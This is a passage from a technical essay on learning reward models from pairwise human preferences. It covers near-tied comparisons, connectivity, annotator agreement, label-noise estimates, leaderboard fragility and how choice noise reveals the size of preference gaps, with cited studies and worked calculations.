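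Connectivity measures whether the training comparisons can distinguish between reward models that differ on the test answers. It is the smallest ratio, over any two models in the class, of how much their predicted gaps differ on the training pairs to how much the models differ on the test answers. If it is close to zero, two models can fit the training data almost equally well and still rank the test answers differently. For a linear reward, Pukdee and colleagues show that connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Σ above after rescaling for the test distribution, which measures the coverage of the worst-covered direction.

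When each option has its own reward, connectivity depends on which pairs annotators compare. Comparing ten options only in a chain, each with the next, gives about a twentieth of the connectivity of comparing every pair equally often. The chain measures the gap between neighbours well, but the errors add up from one end of the chain to the other.

### Testing gaps and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues first tested these ideas on synthetic data, where they knew the true reward. They created 16 random items, used a small neural network to define how well each item suited every other item, and drew comparisons that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. They then trained a second network with the same architecture to recover the rewards.

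One test kept the items in the same order but spaced their rewards evenly. Accuracy rose, most with few comparisons and on the pairs whose rewards had originally been closest. The gain shrank with more data, as the theory predicts. But spacing the rewards evenly can also widen their overall range, so the test does not isolate the effect of the smallest gaps.

In another test, drawing the rejected answers mostly from very good or very bad items lowered both connectivity and accuracy. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, which makes sense because λ describes the two models that are hardest to tell apart, and the true reward may not be one of them.

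The test most relevant to near-ties multiplied all the rewards by a constant and then chose the rejected answers to maximise connectivity. Choosing them this way raised connectivity at every scale but improved accuracy only when the rewards, and so the gaps between them, were large.

Finally, Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, using features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, SHP comes from votes on Reddit answers, and UltraFeedback covers general requests. They tested all four models on UltraFeedback pairs.

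| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the two safety datasets despite its smaller margins, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to better connectivity with the test pairs. UltraFeedback, which had both large margins and high connectivity, did best. These results support the theory only modestly, because there are only four datasets and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. The margins also come from the learned models, since the true ones are unknown, and the test labels came from another reward model instead of people. By the paper's definition, connectivity would be 1 if the training and test pairs followed the same distribution, so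 UltraFeedback's value of 0.0009 is hard to interpret.

### When near-ties are rare

Whether small gaps matter overall depends on how common they are. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, describe this with a margin condition. For each prompt, consider the probability that annotators choose the best answer over a given alternative. The condition limits the share of prompts for which this probability is at most 1/2 + t:

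$$\text{share of prompts}\;\le\;c\,t^{\,\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here c is a constant, and α lies between 0 and 1. A higher α makes the share fall faster as t approaches zero, so near-ties are rarer. In one of their examples, each prompt has two answers, and the better answer's chance of winning is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across prompts. This corresponds to α = 1/2. For 5% of prompts, the better answer wins at most 52.5% of the time, which means a reward gap of about 0.1 or less.

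Luo and colleagues then bound the regret, which is the true reward a system loses on average by picking the answer with the highest learned reward. Let E be the mean squared error of the learned rewards. Prompts with a gap below some cutoff η cost at most η each, and the margin condition limits how many there are. For the other prompts, the system picks the wrong answer only if the error is at least η, which happens for at most about E/η² of them. Choosing η to balance the two contributions gives

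$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\text{constant}\times E^{\,1/(3-2\alpha)}$$

The table shows how the exponent changes, with c set so that the limit on the share of prompts reaches 100% at t = 1/2.

| α | Prompts whose best answer wins at most 52.5% of the time | Regret exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Up to 100% | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | Up to 37% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | Up to 5% | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | Up to 0.01% | 0.67 |
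| Near 1 | Almost none | 1 |

If E is 0.01, the bound is proportional to about 0.22 with an exponent of 1/3 and to 0.01 with an exponent of 1. But the starting exponent of 1/3 is pessimistic. The reward lost on a prompt cannot exceed the model's error on the best answer plus its error on the answer it picks, and this alone gives an exponent of 1/2 with no margin condition. The theorem improves on this only when α is above 1/2.

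The exponent also applies to the error in the rewards, which may shrink slowly as the number of comparisons grows. For deep networks, Luo and colleagues prove a bound on E that depends on coverage, the number of inputs and the smoothness of the true reward. With ten inputs and a reward function that is roughly twice differentiable, the bound falls as n^(−1/7), ignoring logarithms, so halving it takes 128 times as many comparisons. Networks may learn faster than this in practice, since the bound must hold for every reward function of that smoothness.

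In a simulation with 16,384 training comparisons, Luo and colleagues replaced the choice probabilities for 10% to 80% of the pairs with random values between 40% and 60%. As the share of altered pairs grew, regret rose and varied more between runs. The true rewards stayed the same, so the simulation shows the harm from ambiguous answers but doesn't test what happens when near-ties become rarer.

### Noisy answers about well-separated data

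Pooling can also work when every answer is unreliable. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2026) studies methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In its theoretical setting, each prompt has two possible replies, and the preferred one depends on which of two clusters the prompt belongs to. A fraction q of the labels, chosen at random, are reversed.

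Im and Li prove that, after a limited number of training steps, the model's error rate stays close to zero provided that the clusters are concentrated and far enough apart and

$$q\;\le\;\frac12-\text{constant}\times\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n}}$$

where γ measures how tightly the prompts cluster. A label that is wrong with probability q has a probability gap of ε = 1/2 − q, so for loosely clustered data the required n grows as 1/(γ²ε²), apart from logarithms. This is the same inverse-square law as for a single pair, but n now counts the answers about all prompts together. Nobody has to ask about the same prompt twice, because its neighbours in the cluster supply the repeated evidence.

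The experimental results are consistent with this. In simulations, accuracy held up at higher noise rates when the clusters were tighter or the dataset larger. Im and Li also trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two behaviours from an Anthropic evaluation set, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Accuracy held up under more noise for willingness to make "acausal trades" (bargains between agents who cannot communicate) than for desire to remove safety precautions. The model's internal features also separated the preferred and rejected statements more clearly for the first behaviour. With only two behaviours, some other difference between the sets of statements could explain the result.

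Random flips affect clear and close pairs equally, but people make more mistakes on close ones. Im and Li therefore also ran a version where the chance of a flip depended on the reward gap, and found similar trends. In both versions, the wrong labels follow no consistent pattern beyond the effect of the gap. If annotators repeatedly favoured some irrelevant feature, pooling their labels would teach the model to reward that feature.

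### Where pooling fails

Pooling fails when the feature that separates a close pair hardly varies in the data. In the two-feature example, suppose 9,990 of 10,000 comparisons involve answers a full point apart in accuracy and only ten involve answers a full point apart in brevity. The learner then estimates the weight on accuracy precisely but the weight on brevity poorly. The true gap between C and D is 0.1, but the learner's estimate of it has a standard error of about 0.64. It therefore orders them correctly only about 56% of the time, and another 10,000 comparisons of answers that differ in accuracy would barely improve that.

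Zhu and colleagues built a small example in which pooling answers across pairs ranks one pair correctly but can still lead to a bad choice. Options P, Q, R and S have true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. P differs from Q in the same single feature as S differs from R, while Q and R differ only in another feature. Annotators compare P with Q many times and Q with R once. The answers about P and Q eventually show that S is slightly better than R, although nobody has compared those two. But there is a 27% chance that the annotator who compares Q with R prefers Q, the worse option. The best-fitting reward model then gives the feature that separates Q from R a large weight in the wrong direction and ranks P or Q highest. A system that acts on this ranking loses at least 1 unit of reward, however many times annotators compare P with Q.

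Luo and colleagues give a similar example in which annotators compare one option with the others only once. As the annotators answer more questions about the remaining pairs, connectivity falls in proportion to 1/n, which cancels the benefit of the larger dataset.

One precaution is to judge each option by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. Zhu and colleagues prove that this makes the expected loss in their example shrink towards zero as n grows. They see the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original version as a rough form of the same precaution. Such caution stops a system from favouring options that the data barely cover, but it doesn't reveal how to rank them. Zhu and colleagues suggest learning the ranking from new pairs whose feature differences past comparisons cover poorly.

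Good coverage is not enough if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, because the learner then relies on a false assumption to generalize from one pair to another. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by altering the choice probabilities in their synthetic data so that no set of rewards could reproduce them. After 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points when the model was right. Both errors are larger than the better option's 2.5-point advantage at a reward gap of 0.1.

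## What human preference data show about close pairs

In the Bradley–Terry model, choices move gradually towards an even split as two options come closer in value. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee observed this pattern in 1951. Over many sessions, they repeatedly offered Harvard students and members of the National Guard real-money bets on a game with poker dice, in which a player could risk five cents for a chance at a larger prize. Players accepted more often as the prize rose, whereas someone who valued each bet consistently would have refused every prize below some amount and accepted every prize above it. Mosteller and Nogee took the prize that a player accepted half the time as that player's point of indifference.

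The same player faced the same bet repeatedly, so the variation came from within one person. Preference datasets for AI systems rarely ask the same annotator a question twice. Their developers usually report how often different annotators agree, which mixes each person's inconsistency with differences between people.

### How often annotators agree

The annotators for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) cites this figure as a sign of incorrect and ambiguous preferences in the data. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and the crowd workers who produced the HH-RLHF data.

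Recent studies in which people rate one item at a time find at least as much disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected real differences between responses, and the share was 9% for ratings of boundaries and ethical disclaimers. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, two of these experts would put a random pair of responses in the same order about 59% of the time. This estimate may be slightly low, because an expert who is harsh on everything adds to the variance without changing the order. The experts' disagreements were systematic and followed different clinical frameworks.

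To see what an agreement rate implies about reward gaps, suppose two annotators independently pick the better answer with probability 1/2 + ε. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$P(\text{agree})=\left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)^2+\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)^2=\tfrac12+2\varepsilon^2$$

If every pair had the same gap, 72.6% agreement would mean ε = 0.34 and a reward gap of about 1.6. The same rate would also arise if annotators were unanimous on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the other 55%. An agreement rate therefore sets an upper limit on the share of exact ties but doesn't determine that share.

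| Data | Agreement | Reward gap if all pairs were alike | Largest possible share of exact ties | Best possible accuracy against one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 72.6% | 1.6 | 55% | 73–84% |
| HH-RLHF | 63% | 1.1 | 74% | 63–75% |
| Mental-health ratings (converted) | 59% | 0.9 | 83% | 59–71% |

The last column is the accuracy of a perfect reward model, which always picks the better answer but is scored against one annotator's noisy choice. This accuracy is lowest when the pairs are a mixture of unanimous choices and exact ties. Qin and colleagues list 72.0% accuracy on HH-RLHF for a reward model built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. That may be close to the maximum if crowd workers agree with one another about as often as they agreed with Anthropic's researchers.

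Agreement is also a poor way to detect weak preferences, because it depends on the square of ε. At a reward gap of 0.1, two annotators agree 50.1% of the time. A developer would need two judgments on each of about 430,000 such pairs to distinguish that rate from chance at 95% confidence. By comparison, 1,100 votes on a single pair are enough to show which answer is better.

### Accuracy by strength of preference

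Some developers ask annotators how strongly they prefer the answer they chose. For Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, annotators picked the better answer and then graded the difference on a four-point scale. Touvron and colleagues, who described the model, reported how often the reward models for helpfulness and safety agreed with the annotators at each grade. Rounded to whole numbers, the results were:

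| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 81% | 94% |
| Better | 68% | 76% |
| Slightly better | 61% | 66% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55% | 55% |

The reward model's accuracy falls towards one half as the stated preference weakens, much as Mosteller and Nogee's players came closer to an even split. But some of the fall comes from the model's errors. If annotators pick the better answer with probability 1/2 + ε, the model picks it with probability 1/2 + μ, and their errors are independent, they match with probability 1/2 + 2εμ. A match rate of 55% then implies a reward gap of about 0.2 if the model is perfect, or about 0.65 if it is as reliable as the annotators.

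Qin and colleagues had GPT-4 label part of HH-RLHF on a similar four-grade scale. The grades were well spread, whereas the score differences from ordinary reward models clustered around zero. The paper concludes that the reward models lack confidence and fail to separate good answers from bad ones. However, GPT-4's verbal grades and the reward models' scores are on different scales, and a difference near zero is correct for a pair on which people are almost evenly divided. Training with the grades improved accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set only slightly, from 60.8% to 61.7%.

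A reward model can also make the opposite mistake and learn a strong preference where there should be none. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 102 prompts that have several equally good answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. The score depends on whether the reward model ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, and on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

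Among the 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list, scores on this part of the benchmark range from 67.2 to 90.6. The model with the best overall average, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, scored 81.2. Two smaller models in the same series scored only 67.4 and 67.7, although all three scored at least 96 at telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones. A model can evidently be good at spotting clear differences and still treat tied answers unevenly.

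Training can magnify such arbitrary preferences until a language model answers "red" nearly every time. Malik and colleagues want the reward for correctness to outweigh any reward for giving less varied correct answers. But their ties are exact by design, so the scores do not show how well reward models measure a small but real preference.

### What estimates of label noise count

Researchers also try to estimate how many labels in a dataset are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give estimates for five public datasets:

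| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Share flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The figures come from Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. In the standard version of its method, called confident learning, the classifier predicts each example's label after training only on other examples. For each label, the tool averages the classifier's confidence in that label over the examples that carry it. It flags an example when the classifier's confidence in a label other than the given one reaches that other label's average.

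If the classifier can barely tell good answers from bad ones, those averages are close to 50%. Suppose it gives answers labelled "good" an average 52% chance of being good. The tool would then flag an answer labelled "bad" if the classifier gave it a 53% chance of being good. When the predictions are unrelated to the labels, the tool flags about half the dataset.

The 48% for SHP more likely reflects labels that the classifier could not predict from the information it had than labels that annotators reversed at random. If annotators had reversed 48% of the labels at random, SHP would contain almost no information about preferences, yet the linear reward model that Pukdee and colleagues trained on 10,000 SHP comparisons reached 78.4% accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs.

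The form of the data may be part of the reason. Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn from a separate label for each answer. Their 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF are twice the number of comparisons in its training set, which suggests that they labeled every chosen answer good and every rejected answer bad. But an annotator may choose the less rude of two rude answers, or reject the weaker of two excellent ones. A classifier that sees each answer alone would give a low probability to the rude answer's "good" label and the excellent answer's "bad" label, although the annotator made no mistake. The three datasets with few flags all include ratings or severity levels for individual answers, so they don't have this problem.

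Near-ties also produce flags. At a reward gap of 0.1, 47.5% of single votes go to the worse answer, and even a perfect classifier would rate those votes as slightly less likely than the opposite votes. Some are slips, but others reflect the ordinary variation that makes a preference weak. Pan and colleagues themselves observe that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

This matters if a developer deletes the flagged labels. A thousand votes that split 525 to 475 show a slight preference, but if a filter removes most of the 475, the remaining votes appear to show a strong one. Pan and colleagues propose a method that ignores labels that conflict with those of similar examples, and uses the Cleanlab estimate to set the share it ignores. It worked well in their main experiments, in which they reversed 20% of the labels in the three datasets with the fewest flags. On HelpSteer,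 it cut the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. But those reversals were artificial errors, so the experiments do not show what happens to real votes on close pairs.

### A leaderboard that depended on two votes

Public leaderboards fit the Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes, giving each language model one score. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few votes they would have to remove to change the model in first place. Trying every set of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the difference between two models' scores. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to check whether the order had changed.

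| Source of results | Removals that changed first place | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI votes | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI votes | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
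| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena) lifted one preview version of GPT-4 above another. In those votes, the version that rose had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five.

A rough calculation shows how close the two GPT-4 versions must have been. One vote changes a model's score by approximately

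$$\frac{\text{result}-\text{predicted chance of winning}}{\sum p\,(1-p)}$$

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the sum runs over all the model's votes, with p the predicted chance of winning each one. Suppose a model has 7,000 votes and p(1 − p) averages 0.2, so that the sum is 1,400. Removing a loss in a contest it had a 95% chance of winning raises its score by about 0.0007, and removing two raises it by 0.0014. If that is enough to change the order, the reward gap is at most 0.0014, and the better model would win 50.03% of direct comparisons. Ordering the two at 95% confidence would take more than five million such votes. With 7,000 votes for each model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.04, so the data give practically no reason to put either one first.

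In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests that the two votes may have come from people who clicked the wrong answer or were not paying attention. An AI judge also rated both votes as atypical of most users' preferences. But a model with a 95% chance of winning loses one contest in twenty on average, so a few surprising losses are normal even when every voter is careful.

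Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. The gaps between models probably matter too, since MT-bench compares only six models, and Huang and colleagues find that rankings are easier to change when scores are closer. Basketball results also support this explanation, because they are fragile even though they involve no annotators.

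The percentages also need careful interpretation because they tend to be smaller for larger datasets. With 3,355 votes on a single pair, a lead of 95 votes, or 2.8% of the total, just reaches 95% confidence. With 57,477 votes, the lead needed is 394, or 0.7%. A sound result from a large dataset could therefore fail the 1% threshold that Huang and colleagues use for robustness. Chatbot Arena's result is far weaker than that, since dropping two votes was enough to change it.

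Choosing the most damaging votes to remove is also a harsher test than ordinary noise. Huang and colleagues cite a case study by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that more closely resembles everyday careless voting, in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

### How many raters each item needs

A leaderboard usually collects one vote on each of many prompts. An alternative is to ask more people about fewer items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examined this choice for tests that use human ratings to compare two AI models. Raters assigned categories such as "toxic" or "not toxic" rather than choosing between two answers, but the same problem arises when raters are almost evenly split.

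Pandita and colleagues fitted a statistical model to real ratings and used it to simulate new ones. In each simulation, one AI model gave responses with the same probabilities as the human raters, while the other's probabilities were partly random. The researchers varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, then checked whether a significance test could detect a difference between the two models.

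With the right measure of performance, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for every dataset. The successful design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a later account of the work, Korn and Welty (2026) note that most researchers use one to five raters per item, which they consider too few in many cases. A total of 1,000 ratings would not always be enough, because the random part made up 10% to 40% of the second model's probabilities, and a smaller difference between the models would take more ratings to detect.

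The best balance between items and raters also depends on the evaluation measure. Korn and Welty find that adding items generally helps more than adding raters when the measure only checks whether a model matches the majority vote. A majority label is the same whether 51% or 99% of people call a comment toxic. Measures that compare the full distribution of opinion distinguish those cases, and they benefit from more raters per item.

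Close splits can be common. In one dataset, 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity. A model fitted to these ratings implies that two randomly chosen raters agree about 64% of the time, and that for 24% of comments, between 40% and 60% of people would say "toxic". A single rater would disagree with the population majority on about 28% of comments, the majority of a five-person panel on about 18%, and the majority of a 101-person panel on about 5%. The remaining errors come mostly from comments that divide people almost evenly, and halving the error rate takes about four times as many raters.

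These calculations treat every rating as independent, but the same person usually rates many items and may be consistently strict or lenient. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) instead modelled how each rater behaves across items. The best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 for the toxicity data. For DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, it rose from 40 to 100 when the measure was mean absolute error.

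## What choices reveal about the strength of a preference

The order of a person's preferences is enough to pick the best of several guaranteed outcomes, but not to decide when a risk is worth taking. Suppose someone prefers a beach holiday to a city break, and a city break to staying at home. Whether they would swap a guaranteed city break for an even chance of the beach or home depends on how much better each option is than the next. A system that acts for people has to make choices like this, so it needs to know the sizes of reward gaps as well as their signs.

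### Errors as a measure of strength

A person who never made mistakes would choose the beach over the city every time, whether the beach's reward were higher by 0.01 or by 100. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for home, city and beach would therefore produce the same answers as rewards of 0, 0.01 and 100, and repeating the questions would not distinguish them. The Bradley–Terry model has no finite best fit to such answers, because widening the gap between two options always improves the fit when every answer favors the same one. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits L. R. Ford with giving the exact condition for a finite fit in 1957. For every way of splitting the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten an option in the other.

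Someone who errs more often on close pairs reveals more, because the error rate falls as the gap grows. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap gives

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the chance of choosing the better option. If the beach beats the city 73% of the time and the city beats home 88% of the time, the gaps are 1 and 2, so the step from home to the city is twice the step from the city to the beach.

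In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result for comparisons between sequences of actions. They show that noisy comparisons determine more of the reward function than error-free ones do. They stress that this requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form and the learner to have unlimited data, so that it knows each choice probability exactly.

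### The information in one answer

With limited data, the precision of an estimated gap depends on how large the gap is. Let y be 1 if an annotator chooses A and 0 if they choose B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the probability of the answer is

$$y\Delta-\ln\left(1+e^{\Delta}\right)$$

Differentiating with respect to Δ gives y − p, and differentiating again gives −p(1 − p), whichever answer the annotator gave. The size of this second derivative is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply an answer distinguishes the true gap from nearby values. With n independent answers, the variance of the estimated gap is approximately

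$$\frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}=\frac{e^{\Delta}+2+e^{-\Delta}}{n}$$

An answer gives the most information about the gap between two options when they are exactly tied. The table compares how many answers are needed to order a pair by majority vote at 95% confidence with how many are needed to estimate its gap with a standard error of 0.2.

| Reward gap Δ | Information per answer | Variance of the estimated gap | Answers to order the pair | Answers to measure the gap |
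|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 4/n | No order to find | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 4/n | 1,100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 5.1/n | 11 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 9.5/n | 3 | 240 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150/n | 1 | 3,800 |

When two options are nearly tied, it is hard to learn which is better but easy to limit how much better it could be. At a gap of 0.1, a hundred answers usually give an estimate within 0.4 of the true gap, so a developer can rule out a strong preference in either direction without knowing which option is better. When the gap is large, the better option is easy to identify, but the size of the gap is hard to bound from above. At a gap of 5, a single answer favors the better option 99.3% of the time, and a hundred answers are unanimous about half the time. Such a unanimous result supports a gap of at least 3.5, at 95% confidence, but sets no upper limit.

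Answers about near-ties give the most information about the size of a gap, which is one reason some methods for choosing questions favour close pairs. Learning which option is preferred in a near-tie still takes many answers, because the learner has to distinguish a gap of Δ from one of −Δ, and each answer gives only about Δ²/2 of evidence.

### Why learning bounds grow with the range of rewards

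For large gaps the variance grows as e^Δ, and many guarantees for reward learning grow similarly. A small error in a choice probability produces an error in the inferred gap of about that size divided by the slope of the logistic curve, which is again p(1 − p). If a learner's estimate of the probability is a tenth of a percentage point too low, the inferred gap is 0.004 too low at a tie, 0.14 too low at a gap of 5 and 3.1 too low at a gap of 10. A bound that holds for every reward function with gaps up to R must allow for the largest of these errors, so it contains a factor of order e^R or a power of it. In the bound of Zhu and colleagues, this factor is 1/g².

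Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, studied online RLHF, in which annotators compare new answers while the language model is still training. They report that all earlier guarantees for this setting grew exponentially with the range of rewards. Part of the problem is that some methods pair each new answer with one from the original, weaker model. The new answer then wins almost every time, even if it is far from the best possible, so the votes give little guidance on how to improve it.

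Chen and colleagues propose instead drawing the second answer from a more recent version of the model and updating that version at intervals. This keeps more of the comparisons close. They prove that the number of comparisons needed to train a good model then grows only as a power of the reward range.

A similar calculation shows that a learner can measure a large gap more precisely by dividing it into smaller ones. Directly comparing two options with a gap of 10 gives an estimate with a variance of about 22,000/n. If three intermediate options divide the gap into four steps of 2.5, and the learner uses a quarter of its questions on each step, the variance of the estimated total is about 230/n.

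Large gaps can matter even when the goal is only to order a close pair, if the learner has to compare the two options through a third. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example in which A beats C 99% of the time and B beats C 98% of the time. The gaps are 4.60 and 3.89 in log-odds, so A leads B by 0.70 and should beat it 67% of the time. But a trained model that estimates A's chance against C at 99.99% will predict that A beats B 99.5% of the time, and one that estimates it at 98.01% will predict a nearly even split. (The paper prints 96% for the first prediction, but its formula gives 99.5%.) Estimating the gap between A and B through C takes about 67 times as many answers as estimating it equally precisely by comparing them directly.

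### The missing zero and the missing unit

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so it doesn't affect choices. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, state this using the weights e^r, which choices determine only up to a common factor. So a learner cannot tell from comparisons alone whether the options are all good or all bad. Including a reference option, such as refusing to answer, shows which answers are better than refusing, but the learner still needs to know what a refusal is worth.

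Choices also don't reveal the unit of reward, because they depend only on rewards divided by the noise scale s. Suppose Ana's rewards for two options differ by 2 and her noise scale is 1, while Ben's rewards differ by 4 and his noise scale is 2. Both choose the better option 88% of the time. Analysts usually set the scale to 1 because the data cannot determine it, as Bierlaire explains in *Note on the scale parameter*. The convention also varies between models. The logistic model gives the noise in each option a variance of about 1.6, while analysts who use the normal curve often set it to 1. According to the calculation in SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, this difference alone makes the logistic model's estimates about 1.3 times as large as the normal model's.

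The missing unit makes it hard to compare the strength of different people's preferences. If Ana and Ben cared equally but Ben answered in a hurry, his preferences would look weaker than hers. Methods that weight preferences by strength have this problem if they estimate strength from choices. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes that earlier methods did this. It instead collects data on how much people are willing to pay, which at least gives answers in a common currency.

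The ratio of two preference gaps estimated from one person's answers is meaningful only if the noise scale is the same for both. If an annotator judges long legal answers twice as noisily as short poems, a model that assumes a single noise scale will estimate their preferences about legal answers at half their true strength, relative to those about poems. A pair can therefore look nearly tied because the person finds it hard to judge, even if they care a great deal about it.

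### How far the sizes depend on the noise curve

Even with the unit fixed, a learner needs a curve to convert choice frequencies into gaps. Hamilton and colleagues note that the logistic curve and Thurstone's normal curve usually give very similar fitted models. But the two agree less well when one option is nearly always chosen. The table shows the gaps that three curves give for the same frequencies, with each curve stretched to have a slope of 1/4 at zero. The Cauchy curve has much heavier tails than the other two, so it would suit a person who occasionally blunders even when the choice is clear.

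| Share choosing the better option | Gap, logistic | Gap, normal | Gap, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.7 | 41 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 4.9 | 405 |

The choice of curve barely affects estimates of small gaps but largely determines estimates of large ones. The order of the gaps is more reliable, because with any of these curves, a pair that splits 90 to 10 has a larger gap than one that splits 75 to 25, as long as the same curve and noise scale apply to both pairs.

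Data can partly test the choice of curve, because the reward gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the logistic curve predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time, the normal curve 89%, and the Cauchy curve 84%. A few hundred answers could be strong evidence against the Cauchy curve, but distinguishing the logistic curve from the normal one would take thousands. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) found that, for comparisons of two or more options, the choice of curve can also affect how precisely an analyst can estimate the rewards. All three curves are symmetric, and a lopsided curve could make even the inferred order wrong.

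### Behaviour over many steps

Inverse reinforcement learning has further ambiguities, because a person's actions also affect which situations they will face next. Ng and Russell's early algorithms, published in 2000, assume that the observed person acts optimally. Skalse and colleagues show that optimal behaviour is consistent with any reward function under which the same actions are best, so the sizes of the rewards can vary widely. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good, so it also fits the behaviour unless the observer assumes that the person would take each of their best actions some of the time.

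Later algorithms often assume Boltzmann-rational behaviour, the sequential counterpart of the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person takes an action exponentially less often the more long-run reward it gives up. The person's errors then reveal how strong their preferences are, as they do in comparisons. Skalse and colleagues prove that, even when the noise scale is known, two kinds of change to the reward function leave the behaviour the same.

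The first is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each situation s and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount rate γ, which is below 1, is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. Over a whole sequence of steps, the terms cancel in pairs, and all that remains is −Φ of the starting situation. Every course of action from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so none becomes more attractive. Potential shaping thus acts like a separate added constant for each starting point.

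The second change applies when an action has several possible results, because behaviour then depends only on the average reward. Suppose a walker takes a hill road that has a clear view half the time and fog the other half. A reward of 2 for the view and 0 for fog averages 1, as does a reward of −8 for the view and 10 for fog. But in a region where the view is clear 90% of the time, the road's average reward is 1.8 under the first reward function and −6.2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learned reward can be arbitrarily wrong about any action whose results have different probabilities in the training environment and the new one. This requires the reward function to assign separate rewards to different results of the same action.

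Comparisons between sequences of actions can leave less room for such errors. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons determine the reward for every possible step if annotators compare all possible sequences, including single steps and an empty sequence worth zero. The empty sequence fixes the zero point of the reward scale, and the known noise scale fixes its unit. If annotators compare only complete sequences from a starting point, the reward is again determined only up to a form of potential shaping.

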